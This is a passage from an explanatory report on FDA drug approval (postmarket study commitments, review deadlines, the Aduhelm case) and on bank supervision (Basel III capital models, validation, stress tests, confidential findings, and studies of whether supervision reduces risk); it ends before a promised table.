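The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company answers the remaining questions afterwards. In *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, Moore and Furberg (2013) looked at the 20 drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The agency had asked for 85 further studies of these drugs. By 2013 the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments (31%) and submitted results for another eight.

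Newer figures aren't much better. According to the 2024 edition of the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, 35% of the studies the agency required in the 2018 financial year were complete and accepted after at least six years. Another 24% were behind schedule, and the FDA had released companies from 20%, for instance because a study was no longer feasible. Across all years, 30% of outstanding requirements were off schedule.

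When an earlier analysis found that companies had completed 54% of studies after five or six years, FDA officials objected that it ignored justifiable delays, RAPS reported. Some delays are surely reasonable, since patients have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a more positive July 2026 study, which found that companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. But the FDA imposes nearly 300 new requirements a year, so these trials are a small part of the total. The FDA's own records are probably a better guide to overall performance.

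Delays matter most after accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant before a company has shown that patients benefit. The company only has to show that the drug changes something likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size, and then run a trial to confirm the benefit. HCPLive reported that 54 of 100 confirmatory trials completed or due by September 2021 were late. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval. That should help, because the company then has to start the trial while it still needs the approval.

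### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their applications, and the agency has agreed to meet deadlines in return. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for most of the FDA's drug review work. Congress renews the system every five years, after the agency negotiates its terms with the industry.

The money paid for faster reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under this system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs reviewed under the system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

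But deadlines may also lead reviewers to approve drugs before they have resolved their doubts. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and his colleagues Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the link disappeared in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data and maintained that the pattern was still there.

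Downing and colleagues later found a similar but smaller association, with 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved near the deadline. The deadline may not have caused this difference. Reviewers decide easy cases quickly and spend longest on drugs with worrying evidence, so riskier drugs would tend to be approved near the deadline anyway. Downing and colleagues found fewer problems among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, and Doernberg and colleagues found that safety actions came sooner for drugs whose reviews lasted more than 400 days. Both results fit this explanation, though deadline pressure may still add to the risk.

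The pressure on FDA reviewers has probably grown. The agency cut roughly 3,500 jobs in April 2025, and the law firm DLA Piper attributes delays in product reviews to the cuts. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reports that the agency still met nearly all its deadlines for novel products that year. It may have become more efficient, or it may be checking less.

### Aduhelm

The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, led many people to suspect that the agency had become too close to the company. In March 2019, Biogen had stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested they would fail. When more data came in, one trial showed slightly slower decline at the highest dose, and the other showed no benefit.

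In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA's own statistical reviewer was also unconvinced. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned.

The FDA defended its approval of Aduhelm by saying it had answered a different question from the one it put to the advisers. It agreed that the trials left doubt about whether patients benefited, so it used accelerated approval. Aduhelm clearly removed amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA considered this reasonably likely to slow the disease. It also argued that people with a fatal illness and few treatments would accept some uncertainty. In 2022 a trial of lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, found that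 it modestly slowed patients' decline, which gave the FDA's theory some support.

The procedure is harder to defend. The FDA had told its advisers that it was not treating plaque as a substitute for evidence of benefit, then approved the drug based on its effect on plaque without consulting them again. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers, though an internal FDA review had considered the contacts appropriate. This does not show that fees influenced the decision, since reviewers can also become less impartial after months of working on a problem with a company's scientists, or because they want to help desperate patients.

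Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial that the FDA had required.

### The case that approval costs too much

A reviewer who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain it to Congress and the victims' families. If she delays a good drug, more people may die, but nobody will know which of them it would have saved. This gives the FDA a reason to be more cautious than patients would want. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, each year of unnecessary delay means 5,000 people die who could have been saved. Other drugs are never developed because companies decide the trials would cost too much.

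The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in 1973. In 1962 Congress had required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell afterwards from more than 40 a year to about 16. He used the size of the market to predict how many would have appeared under the old law, and concluded that the new law had caused most of the fall.

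This might have been worthwhile if the missing drugs would have been useless. Peltzman tested this by looking at sales, reasoning that doctors who tried a useless drug would stop prescribing it. He found little sign that the drugs introduced before 1962 were worse than the later ones. Overall, he estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drugs.

A more recent version of the argument concerns how much proof the FDA requires. By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which threshold would do the least total harm for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the threshold was 24% to 28%, so the usual standard would reject far too many promising drugs. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the convention. This seems to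 me a stronger criticism than the claim that the FDA is generally too strict.

The FDA has been asking for less evidence. Narayan and colleagues found that 59% of the new drugs approved in 2016 were supported by three or more trials, while 69% of those approved in 2024 were supported by one. The agency's 2026 policy of normally accepting a single trial therefore mostly confirms its existing practice.

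### Replies to the cost argument

Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of the decline in new drugs, which began around 1959, before the law changed. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had no such law at the time. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American rules contributed substantially to the decline but did not cause all of it.

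Peltzman's evidence that the earlier drugs worked is weaker. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had cleared under the old law, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for decades, which weakens Peltzman's test because it relies on doctors to notice when a drug doesn't work. If a pill cuts the risk of a heart attack or death from 10% to 7%, a doctor who gives it to 100 patients can expect three fewer heart attacks or deaths, and she can't tell that from luck.

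Large trials can detect such differences, but companies have little reason to run them voluntarily because much of the benefit goes to patients, insurers and rival firms. Mezher (2019), in *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication*, reports that when the FDA doesn't require further studies, companies rarely retest a drug for its first approved use. This supports the AI Now Institute's view that the approval requirement produced much of what people know about drugs.

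Good drugs also sell better when people trust drugs in general. Commenting on Moore and Furberg's study of drugs approved in 2008, Carpenter argued that weaker requirements would erode this trust, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines expedited FDA drug approvals, safety questions remain* (2013). He worried that tests of effectiveness would come to involve about 100 patients instead of 500. The study found that drugs that got expedited review spent a median of 5.1 years in clinical development, compared with 7.5 years for the others, but companies tested them for effectiveness in a median of only 104 patients.

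Required trials are useful only if they measure the outcome that matters. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors assumed that suppressing them would prevent deaths after a heart attack. In 1989 a trial funded by the US government found that 7.7% of the patients taking these drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo.

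## How do bank supervisors work inside a bank?

Bank supervisors require a bank to be able to survive losses of a certain size, and they check throughout the year whether it understands the risks it is taking. They have no equivalent of the FDA's decision on a new drug, because a large bank makes thousands of loans a day without asking permission.

### The three pillars

Basel III has three parts, called pillars, which the Basel Committee carried over from its previous agreement, Basel II:

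- Pillar 1 sets minimum capital. It contains formulas for the losses a bank could suffer on loans, on trading, and from operational failures such as fraud.
- Pillar 2 is supervisory review. The bank has to assess all its own risks, including those the formulas leave out, and officials judge the assessment. They can demand more capital or better controls.
- Pillar 3 is public disclosure. The bank has to publish figures on its capital and risks, so that investors can charge a risky bank more for their money.

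Officials go inside the bank because of Pillar 2. Suppose two banks hold equally risky mortgages, but one has made all its loans in a single town that depends on one factory. The Pillar 1 formulas treat the two banks alike, so someone has to spot the added risk of relying on that factory. Basel III also leaves to Pillar 2 the risk that rising interest rates will cut the value of a bank's long-term bonds, which brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

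American officials seldom use the word "pillar", because they were examining banks more than a century before the Basel Committee existed. Tarullo points out that Congress has never told supervisors how safe a bank should be. Banks have to take some risk, because a bank that took none could hold little except government bonds and would lend nothing to households or businesses. He argues that the capital rules now set how much risk society accepts in return for more lending, and that supervisors should stop banks from undermining that choice, deliberately or by accident. For example, a bank can obey every rule and still find a new kind of loan that is riskier than the capital formulas indicate.

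### How a risk weight becomes a capital requirement

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, including profits it has kept. The bank doesn't have to repay it, so losses fall on capital before they reach depositors.

Suppose a European bank has lent €100 billion to homebuyers. If the standard risk weight for these loans is 50%, the bank has €50 billion of risk-weighted assets. Basel III requires top-quality capital, mostly ordinary shares and retained profits, of at least 4.5% of that figure, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A bank can dip into the buffer, but it then has to limit its dividends and bonuses. Together they come to 7%:

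€100 billion × 50% × 7% = €3.5 billion

If the supervisor has approved the bank's internal model, and the model puts the weight at 30%, the requirement falls:

€100 billion × 30% × 7% = €2.1 billion

The bank has the same borrowers as before, but €1.4 billion less capital to absorb losses on their loans. This raises its shareholders' return. If the mortgages earn €500 million a year, the return is 14% on €3.5 billion of capital and 24% on €2.1 billion. A bank therefore has a strong reason to want a model that gives low risk weights, even if nobody there is dishonest.

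The bank doesn't choose the 30% directly. It estimates how many borrowers will default in an average year and how much it loses on each default, and a formula in the Basel rules does the rest. Say the bank's model estimates that 1% of borrowers default and that the bank loses 24% of each defaulted loan. The formula then estimates how many would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse:

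defaults in a very bad year = N[(N⁻¹(1%) + √0.15 × N⁻¹(99.9%)) ÷ √0.85] ≈ 11%

Here N is the cumulative bell curve and N⁻¹ is its inverse. The 0.15, which the rules fix for mortgages, represents how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. Since the bank should cover ordinary losses out of its income, the formula counts only the extra ones:

24% × (11% − 1%) = 2.4% of the loans

Multiplying by 12.5 turns this into a risk weight of 30%. (The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, the minimum for all types of capital together.)

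If the model had forecast a default rate of 2% instead of 1%, the same formula would give a weight of about 47% and a capital requirement of €3.3 billion, about €1.2 billion more.

Basel III has two backstops against models that are too optimistic. One is the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3% of everything the bank holds, or €3 billion here, although some of that capital can be of slightly lower quality. The other is the output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If these mortgages were the bank's whole business, the floor would be €36.25 billion, raising the capital requirement from €2.1 billion to about €2.5 billion. American law already goes further by making the largest US banks calculate their requirements with both internal models and standard weights and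 meet the higher one, so a model can't take them below the standard figure.

### Approving a model and re-checking it

The European Central Bank (ECB) decides whether each of the largest banks in the euro area can use its own credit model to calculate its capital requirement. The bank must normally have used a broadly similar system for rating borrowers for at least three years before applying, and must have at least five years of data on defaults.

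The bank also has to use the ratings in its ordinary business, for example to decide who gets a mortgage. This prevents it from using a cautious model for lending and a more optimistic one for the regulator. If the bank's estimate of 1% is too low, it will misprice its own loans as well as mislead the ECB.

The ECB sends a team to investigate the bank's model. The investigators compare the model's data with loan files, recalculate some of the results, and check how the bank defines a default. They also check whether the data include a recession, because a model built only on data from good years will probably underestimate defaults. The ECB can refuse permission to use the model, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as holding extra capital until the bank fixes a flaw.

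Even after approval, the bank needs new permission to make a material change to the model. The supervisor has to review each approved model at least every three years and can withdraw its permission. European banks also report their estimates for comparable portfolios every year, so that officials can spot a bank whose figures are unusually low. Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB re-examined models at 65 banks, and its demands led to an increase of about 12% in the risk-weighted assets those models covered.

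Comparing forecasts with results works best for trading, where results arrive every day. A bank's trading model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred, or two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. Basel's traditional test counts the days when losses exceeded the estimate. Up to four puts the model in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, where the bank may need more capital, and ten or more in a red zone. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the red zone. But a model that is wrong twice as often as it should be still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone, so a year of good results isn't strong evidence that a model is accurate.

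Mortgage models are much harder to test. If a bank has 500,000 borrowers and expects 5,000 to default, 10,000 defaults might mean the model is bad or there was a recession. The bank can't test its forecast for the worst year in a thousand against experience. Supervisors therefore spend much of their effort examining how the bank built the model and who inside the bank tried to find fault with it.

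### Independent validation and "effective challenge"

Officials can't check every model at a bank that has thousands of them, so they expect the bank to do most of the checking. In the United States, the Fed and the two other federal bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on this in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of validation:

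- Checking conceptual soundness means asking whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what really happened.
- Ongoing monitoring looks for signs that the model is getting worse as customers, products or markets change.

Validation is independent when the people doing it didn't build the model and don't gain from its approval. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find a flaw, are independent enough to report it, and have enough standing to get the model changed.

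Suppose a validator discovers that the data for a bank's mortgage model start in 2012, after the housing crash. She may keep quiet if her bonus depends on the head of mortgage lending. If she works in a separate department but the lending staff can ignore her memo, the bank has independent validation without effective challenge.

The rest of the guidance is fairly flexible. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it lets them check a model more or less thoroughly depending on how much money is at stake. Banks would normally validate a model before using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it before validation, with extra limits or closer monitoring. The Federal Reserve also says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. That is true, but an examiner can more easily verify that validators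 work in a separate department than that their work is rigorous.

Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Making the guidance optional addresses a common complaint from banks that examiners had turned the old guidance into a checklist. It also means an examiner who finds weak model validation may have to connect it to a wider danger before she can demand a change.

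The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. For example, it covers a statistical model that scores mortgage applications but not a chatbot that summarises the applicants' documents. The bank should still have suitable controls on the chatbot. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

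### Who the supervisors are

The best public description of daily bank supervision is *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), written by economists and officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the Fed that oversees most of Wall Street. It draws on interviews with supervisors and on internal records mostly from 2014. It describes the supervisors' work but does not assess whether that work was effective.

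The New York Fed assigned each of the largest firms its own team of 8 to 21 people, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, added the equivalent of nine full-time staff per firm on average. A typical firm therefore had about 20 supervisors, while the largest banks employ more than 200,000 people. Other agencies supervise some of a bank's subsidiaries, and the Fed relies on their reports as far as it can.

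Each member of the supervisory team deals with bank staff of corresponding rank. A senior supervisory officer deals with the chief executive and the board. Financial analysts meet the finance director, and other members of the team meet the heads of business lines such as mortgages or trading. The risk specialists talk to the bank's internal auditors and the staff of its chief risk officer.

In the decade before 2014, the New York Fed's supervisory teams spent about 90% of their hours in offices at the bank they supervised. By 2014 this had fallen to about 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own building. The teams could now read the bank's internal systems remotely, and managers thought that distance would make them more independent. For a similar reason, team members had to switch to supervising another firm after five years at most, barring special circumstances.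 Senior officers stayed for an average of only 2.3 years. That reduces the risk that an officer will start to see things the bank's way, but it leaves little time to learn how a huge bank works.

The Fed now has fewer people for this work. Tarullo cites a plan from October 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

### A year at a large bank

Suppose an American bank has doubled its mortgage lending in Florida in two years. Under the New York Fed's process, supervisors would respond roughly as follows.

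The team starts the year by writing a plan that lists the bank's biggest risks, including Florida mortgages. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve System sets the final priorities for the largest firms and revisits them twice a year. The team tries to leave some time free for surprises. It doesn't show the plan to the bank, so the bank can't tidy up only the areas the team intends to examine.

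Most of the work is routine monitoring. The team can ask for any report or data the bank produces, and it receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on profits, risks and controls. It is especially interested in reports that the bank wrote for its own managers and directors, because these show what the decision-makers knew. There is far too much material to read closely, so the supervisors mainly look for changes. For example, a monthly report might show that more Florida borrowers have missed their first payment.

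The team then raises this in its meetings. Eisenbach and colleagues give "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" as a typical question. Supervisors often ask several people the same question. If the head of mortgages says the bank checks every borrower's income, and someone in the risk department says it checks only some, the team knows where to look.

It could then investigate informally, with extra meetings, special requests for data and a few tests of individual loans. Supervisors often prefer this because it's faster and more flexible. Or they could open a targeted examination, which has set stages:

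1. The team writes to the bank to announce the examination and request documents.
2. It writes a memo that sets out the questions and how it will answer them.
3. Examiners test the bank's practice against its own policies, the rules, or what similar banks do. Here they might pull 200 loan files and look for proof of income.
4. They write up their findings, which colleagues and managers at the Fed review.
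5. They present the results to the bank in a meeting and then send a formal report.

Examinations that covered a single firm took up only about 13% of the staff time the New York Fed spent on the largest firms in 2014. Routine monitoring and other tasks took up about 60%.

Much of the remaining work compared several banks on one issue. If four banks have lent heavily in Florida and only one doesn't check incomes, that bank will find it hard to argue that checking is impractical. Comparisons can also expose a danger that no single bank can see, such as all four planning to sell the same bonds in a crisis. In one long-running programme, three federal agencies jointly review large loans that several banks share. Without this joint review, one bank could classify its part of a loan as sound while another classified its part as doubtful.

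Supervisors adopted parts of this system because of the 2008 crisis. Before the New York Fed reorganised in 2011, risk specialists went from bank to bank on short projects, and fewer than 5% of them spent most of their time on a single firm, a share that later rose above 30%. The new teams had to study how a bank made its money as well as whether it had good controls. They would now have reason to question fast growth in profits from Florida, for example, even if every control seemed to work.

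### Stress tests

Once a year, the Fed estimates how the largest banks would fare in a severe recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments. The Fed relies on this data but uses its own models, rather than the banks' models, to project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters.

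The test results help set the bank's capital requirement. Suppose a bank's top-quality capital starts at 12% of its risk-weighted assets and falls 3.6 points in the test, to a low of 8.4%. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.4 points, to get a "stress capital buffer" of 4%. This replaces the standard 2.5% buffer on top of the 4.5% minimum, so the bank has to hold 8.5% instead of 7%. The biggest banks face a further surcharge because their failure would do more damage.

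A bank's result can change a lot from one year to the next because the Fed changes the scenario. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to ask every year for public comments on its models and scenarios (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If the bank's fall in the previous year's test was 2.6 points, averaging would reduce its buffer from 4% to 3.5%.

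Banks had long objected that they couldn't plan for or contest a requirement set by models they weren't allowed to see. Publishing the models could also help outside experts find mistakes in them. But a bank that knows exactly how the test works can move into assets whose risk the test underestimates, and if several banks do so, they will all be exposed to the same flaw.

### Ratings, findings and orders

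The team's work over the year also goes into a rating. At the time of the study, firms received an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 and separate grades for areas such as risk management and financial condition. Officials normally reviewed the grades of all the largest firms together, so that one team wasn't stricter than another. The Fed has since switched these firms to three separate grades, for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A bad rating can stop a bank from buying a competitor or opening branches. In November 2025 the Fed relaxed this rule, so that one moderately poor grade out of the three no longer triggers the restrictions.

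If examiners find that the bank skipped income checks on 40 of the 200 Florida loans, they will probably issue a "matter requiring attention", which describes the problem and gives the bank a reasonable time to fix it. A more serious or repeated problem becomes a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank typically writes a plan, and the examiners later check that the bank has carried it out and that the fix is likely to last.

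The next level is a private agreement between the bank and the Fed, which often restricts the bank's activities while it deals with several problems. The highest level is formal action, such as a written agreement, cease-and-desist order or fine. Eisenbach and colleagues counted the actions that applied to the largest firms under the New York Fed between January 2011 and November 2014, rounding each figure to the nearest ten.

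| Action | Issued | Average time to close | Still open in November 2014 | Average age of open actions | Normally public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | 1.4 years | 660 | 1.7 years | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | 1.0 year | 50 | 1.8 years | No |
| Private agreements | 20 | – | 20 | 2.3 years | No |
| Formal actions | 20 | 0.5 years | 10 | 2.7 years | Mostly |

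Roughly 97% of the actions were findings in the two mildest categories, and the average firm received more than 100 of these in under four years. Half of the matters requiring attention were still open at the end of the period, so the true average time to fix one was longer than 1.4 years, since the slowest cases hadn't finished. Even the "immediate" matters took a year on average to close, though banks may have dealt with the most serious risks much sooner.

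Supervisors don't have to start with the mildest action, but they can escalate if a bank is slow to fix problems. In 2018, for instance, after scandals that included opening accounts without customers' consent, the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. The Fed lifted the limit in June 2025.

For much of American history, Tarullo recounts, the main legal threat against a national bank was to close it, which could do more harm than the bank's unsafe practices. In 1966 Congress let the banking agencies order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and remove the bank officials responsible, and in 1978 it let them impose fines too. Most of what supervisors tell banks to do still isn't legally binding, but banks usually comply because they know that orders, removals or fines could follow.

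### Why the findings are confidential

Supervisors keep most findings secret mainly because publishing a bank's problems can make them worse. If the Fed announced that a bank had a weak rating, large depositors might withdraw their money the same day, and even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. Supervisors might also hold back criticism until they were certain if they knew it would all become public, and by then it could be too late to fix the problem.

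Secrecy also makes banks more willing to share bad news. A loan officer can write frankly that a customer is in trouble without worrying that the customer or a competitor will read the file. Federal law lets a bank give its supervisors documents covered by attorney–client privilege without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. If banks feared that their documents would end up in shareholder lawsuits, they would hand over less and put less in writing.

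Confidentiality mainly hurts people outside the bank. A shareholder in the Florida lender can't learn that examiners found a fifth of the files they opened lacked income checks. Outsiders also can't easily judge the supervisors. A finding may stay open for three years because the problem is hard to fix or because the supervisor is too patient, and the public normally knows nothing about it until the bank fails. Banks also complain that they can't publish a finding to argue that it is wrong.

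Some of the secrecy is probably unnecessary. The Fed has published stress test results for individual banks since 2009, when it announced during the financial crisis that ten of the 19 largest needed about $75 billion more capital in total. No run followed, and investors seem to have been reassured, though the US government had also promised to supply any capital the banks couldn't raise. The ECB publishes the extra capital it requires from each large bank under Pillar 2 if the bank agrees, and most do. Neither practice reveals loan files or supervisors' tentative suspicions. Bank supervisors could also follow the PCAOB, which gives audit firms 12 months to fix a weakness before publishing it.

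### How far countries have adopted Basel III

The United States, the EU and the UK adopted the first part of Basel III, including the 7% requirement and the leverage ratio, in the years after the Basel Committee agreed on it in 2010. They have been slower to adopt the final 2017 part, which changes how banks calculate risk-weighted assets and adds the output floor.

The EU has applied most of the final rules since January 2025. It is raising the output floor in steps, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. The floor is 55% in 2026, so the bank with €100 billion of mortgages would have a floor of €27.5 billion and could still use its model's figure of €30 billion. The EU has twice postponed the new rules on trading risk, most recently to January 2027, largely because it didn't want its banks to face them before American banks did. The UK scheduled its version, Basel 3.1, to start the same month,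 and its rules on internal models for trading to start a year later.

The United States hasn't adopted the final Basel III rules yet. In July 2023, regulators proposed a version that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%, but they dropped it after fierce opposition from the banks. The regulators issued a new package in March 2026, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes as their second full attempt. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Fed to finalise the rules by the end of the month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

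The proposed US version of Basel III is stricter than Basel about models but easier on banks overall. Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), the largest banks would no longer use internal models to calculate capital for credit or operational risk, whereas Basel still allows them for many loans. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that this proposal and other recent rule changes, if they all took effect as written, would together cut the main category of capital that banks must hold by 5.6% to 7.9% compared with November 2025.

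## Does supervision make banks safer, and can banks be trusted to measure their own risk?

Supervisors spend most of their time on the largest and riskiest banks, so the most closely supervised banks could be the most likely to get into trouble even if supervision works. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need a case in which some banks got more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their financial health.

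### The supervisors who wouldn't move to Dallas

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, found such a case among American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In 1983 the authorities moved the office that supervised the associations in five southern states from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport links. Of the 48 employees in the office's supervision division, 37 quit rather than move, leaving only two field supervisors for almost 500 institutions. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled no more than three.

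Examinations in the region fell by 28%, and most of those still held lasted less than a day. The shortage continued until early 1986, when other regions lent 250 staff for an intensive six-week effort. Largely because of what the visiting staff found, the office sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

Federally chartered associations followed the same rules across the country, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare those in the affected region with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Recent laws had allowed the associations to make commercial property loans, construction loans and similar investments. As a share of assets, these rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected region than elsewhere, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The gap stopped growing when the borrowed supervisors arrived. The affected associations also grew 15%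 to 21% faster than the others.

Over the same period, these associations looked safer in official reports because their reported capital ratios improved slightly. The ratios improved only because the associations made more use of items such as goodwill, which the rules counted as capital. Without these items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets compared with associations elsewhere.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk caused about 24 more failures, which cost the government's insurance fund roughly $5.4 billion. Each failure also cost more relative to the association's size, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent associations.

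The oil and property boom in Texas is unlikely to explain the increase in risk. Associations in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the affected region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. This is strong evidence that the loss of supervisors caused the extra risk. However, the case was extreme, because supervision almost disappeared just after small lenders had gained the freedom to make riskier loans. It is therefore weak evidence of how much one more supervisor would add to a team of twenty at a huge modern bank.

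### Banks that get extra attention

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studied smaller differences in supervision at larger banks. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In 2014 the largest bank in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A bank with $20 billion would therefore rank near the top in St. Louis and far down in New York.

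Hirtle and colleagues expected each district's managers to concentrate on their own largest banks, and supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed this. The five or so largest banks in each district received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and risk would predict.

The researchers then matched top banks with similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The top banks' share of bad loans was about a quarter lower, and their profits fluctuated about 40% less. The differences were larger when the industry was in trouble. The top banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly, which is evidence against the complaint that close supervision holds back lending.

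The study estimates that increasing supervisory hours by 20% reduces the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9% to 10%. This makes the bank safer by about as much as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, which is large compared with Basel III's basic requirement of 7%.

This evidence is less conclusive than the evidence from the Little Rock case. The difference in bad loans was only marginally significant. A district's top banks might also have other advantages, such as more loyal customers, though the study matched banks on their share of local deposits. The study leaves out the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank elsewhere was similar enough for comparison.

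Tarullo notes that most researchers in this field have links to the banking agencies because they need access to confidential data. All five researchers behind these two studies worked for the Federal Reserve, although Kandrac and Schlusche were studying a different agency. Tarullo concludes that the research as a whole suggests supervision makes banks safer, but not that it reliably catches serious weaknesses at banks that obey the rules.

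### Do banks underestimate their own risk?

In 2007, Germany began letting banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses loan records up to 2012 to examine whether the banks took advantage of this to underestimate their risk.

Supervisors approved each bank's models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under its own models and others still under the standard risk weights. It estimated the chance of default for both, but only the estimates in the approved models affected its capital requirement.

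Behn and colleagues compared different banks' estimates, made in the same year, of the chance that the same firm would default within a year. An estimate counted towards a bank's capital requirement only if the bank had approval to use its model for that loan. The estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

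Several other results suggest that this wasn't an innocent error:

- Banks charged similar or higher interest rates on the loans with the lower estimates, so they seem to have known that these borrowers weren't safer.
- Banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates, even for the same firm.
- The errors were largest for the loans on which a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital.

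If banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, the capital requirement for the loans under approved models would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher.

However, the banks don't seem to have simply rewritten their numbers, because their estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly when the loans moved to an approved model. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, lenders might have learned to favour borrowers who looked safer to the model than they were. An examiner looking for falsified estimates wouldn't have found any, and supervisors had already approved these models.

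Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other banks in the same syndicate. This held after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it isn't only a matter of weak banks having bad models. In a 2014 draft, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, they found that banks' average estimates of the chance of default differed by as much as one percentage point. A gap that large could raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

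European supervisors have re-examined many models since then, so banks may underestimate risk less today. But the German results show that prior approval of the models did not by itself prevent banks from underestimating risk.

### How much the output floor helps

Basel III's output floor limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate of its own risk. Under the full floor of 72.5%, the European bank with €100 billion of mortgages must hold at least €2.54 billion of capital, however low a risk weight it calculates.

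The table applies the formula for mortgages from the earlier example to three different estimates of how many borrowers default each year.

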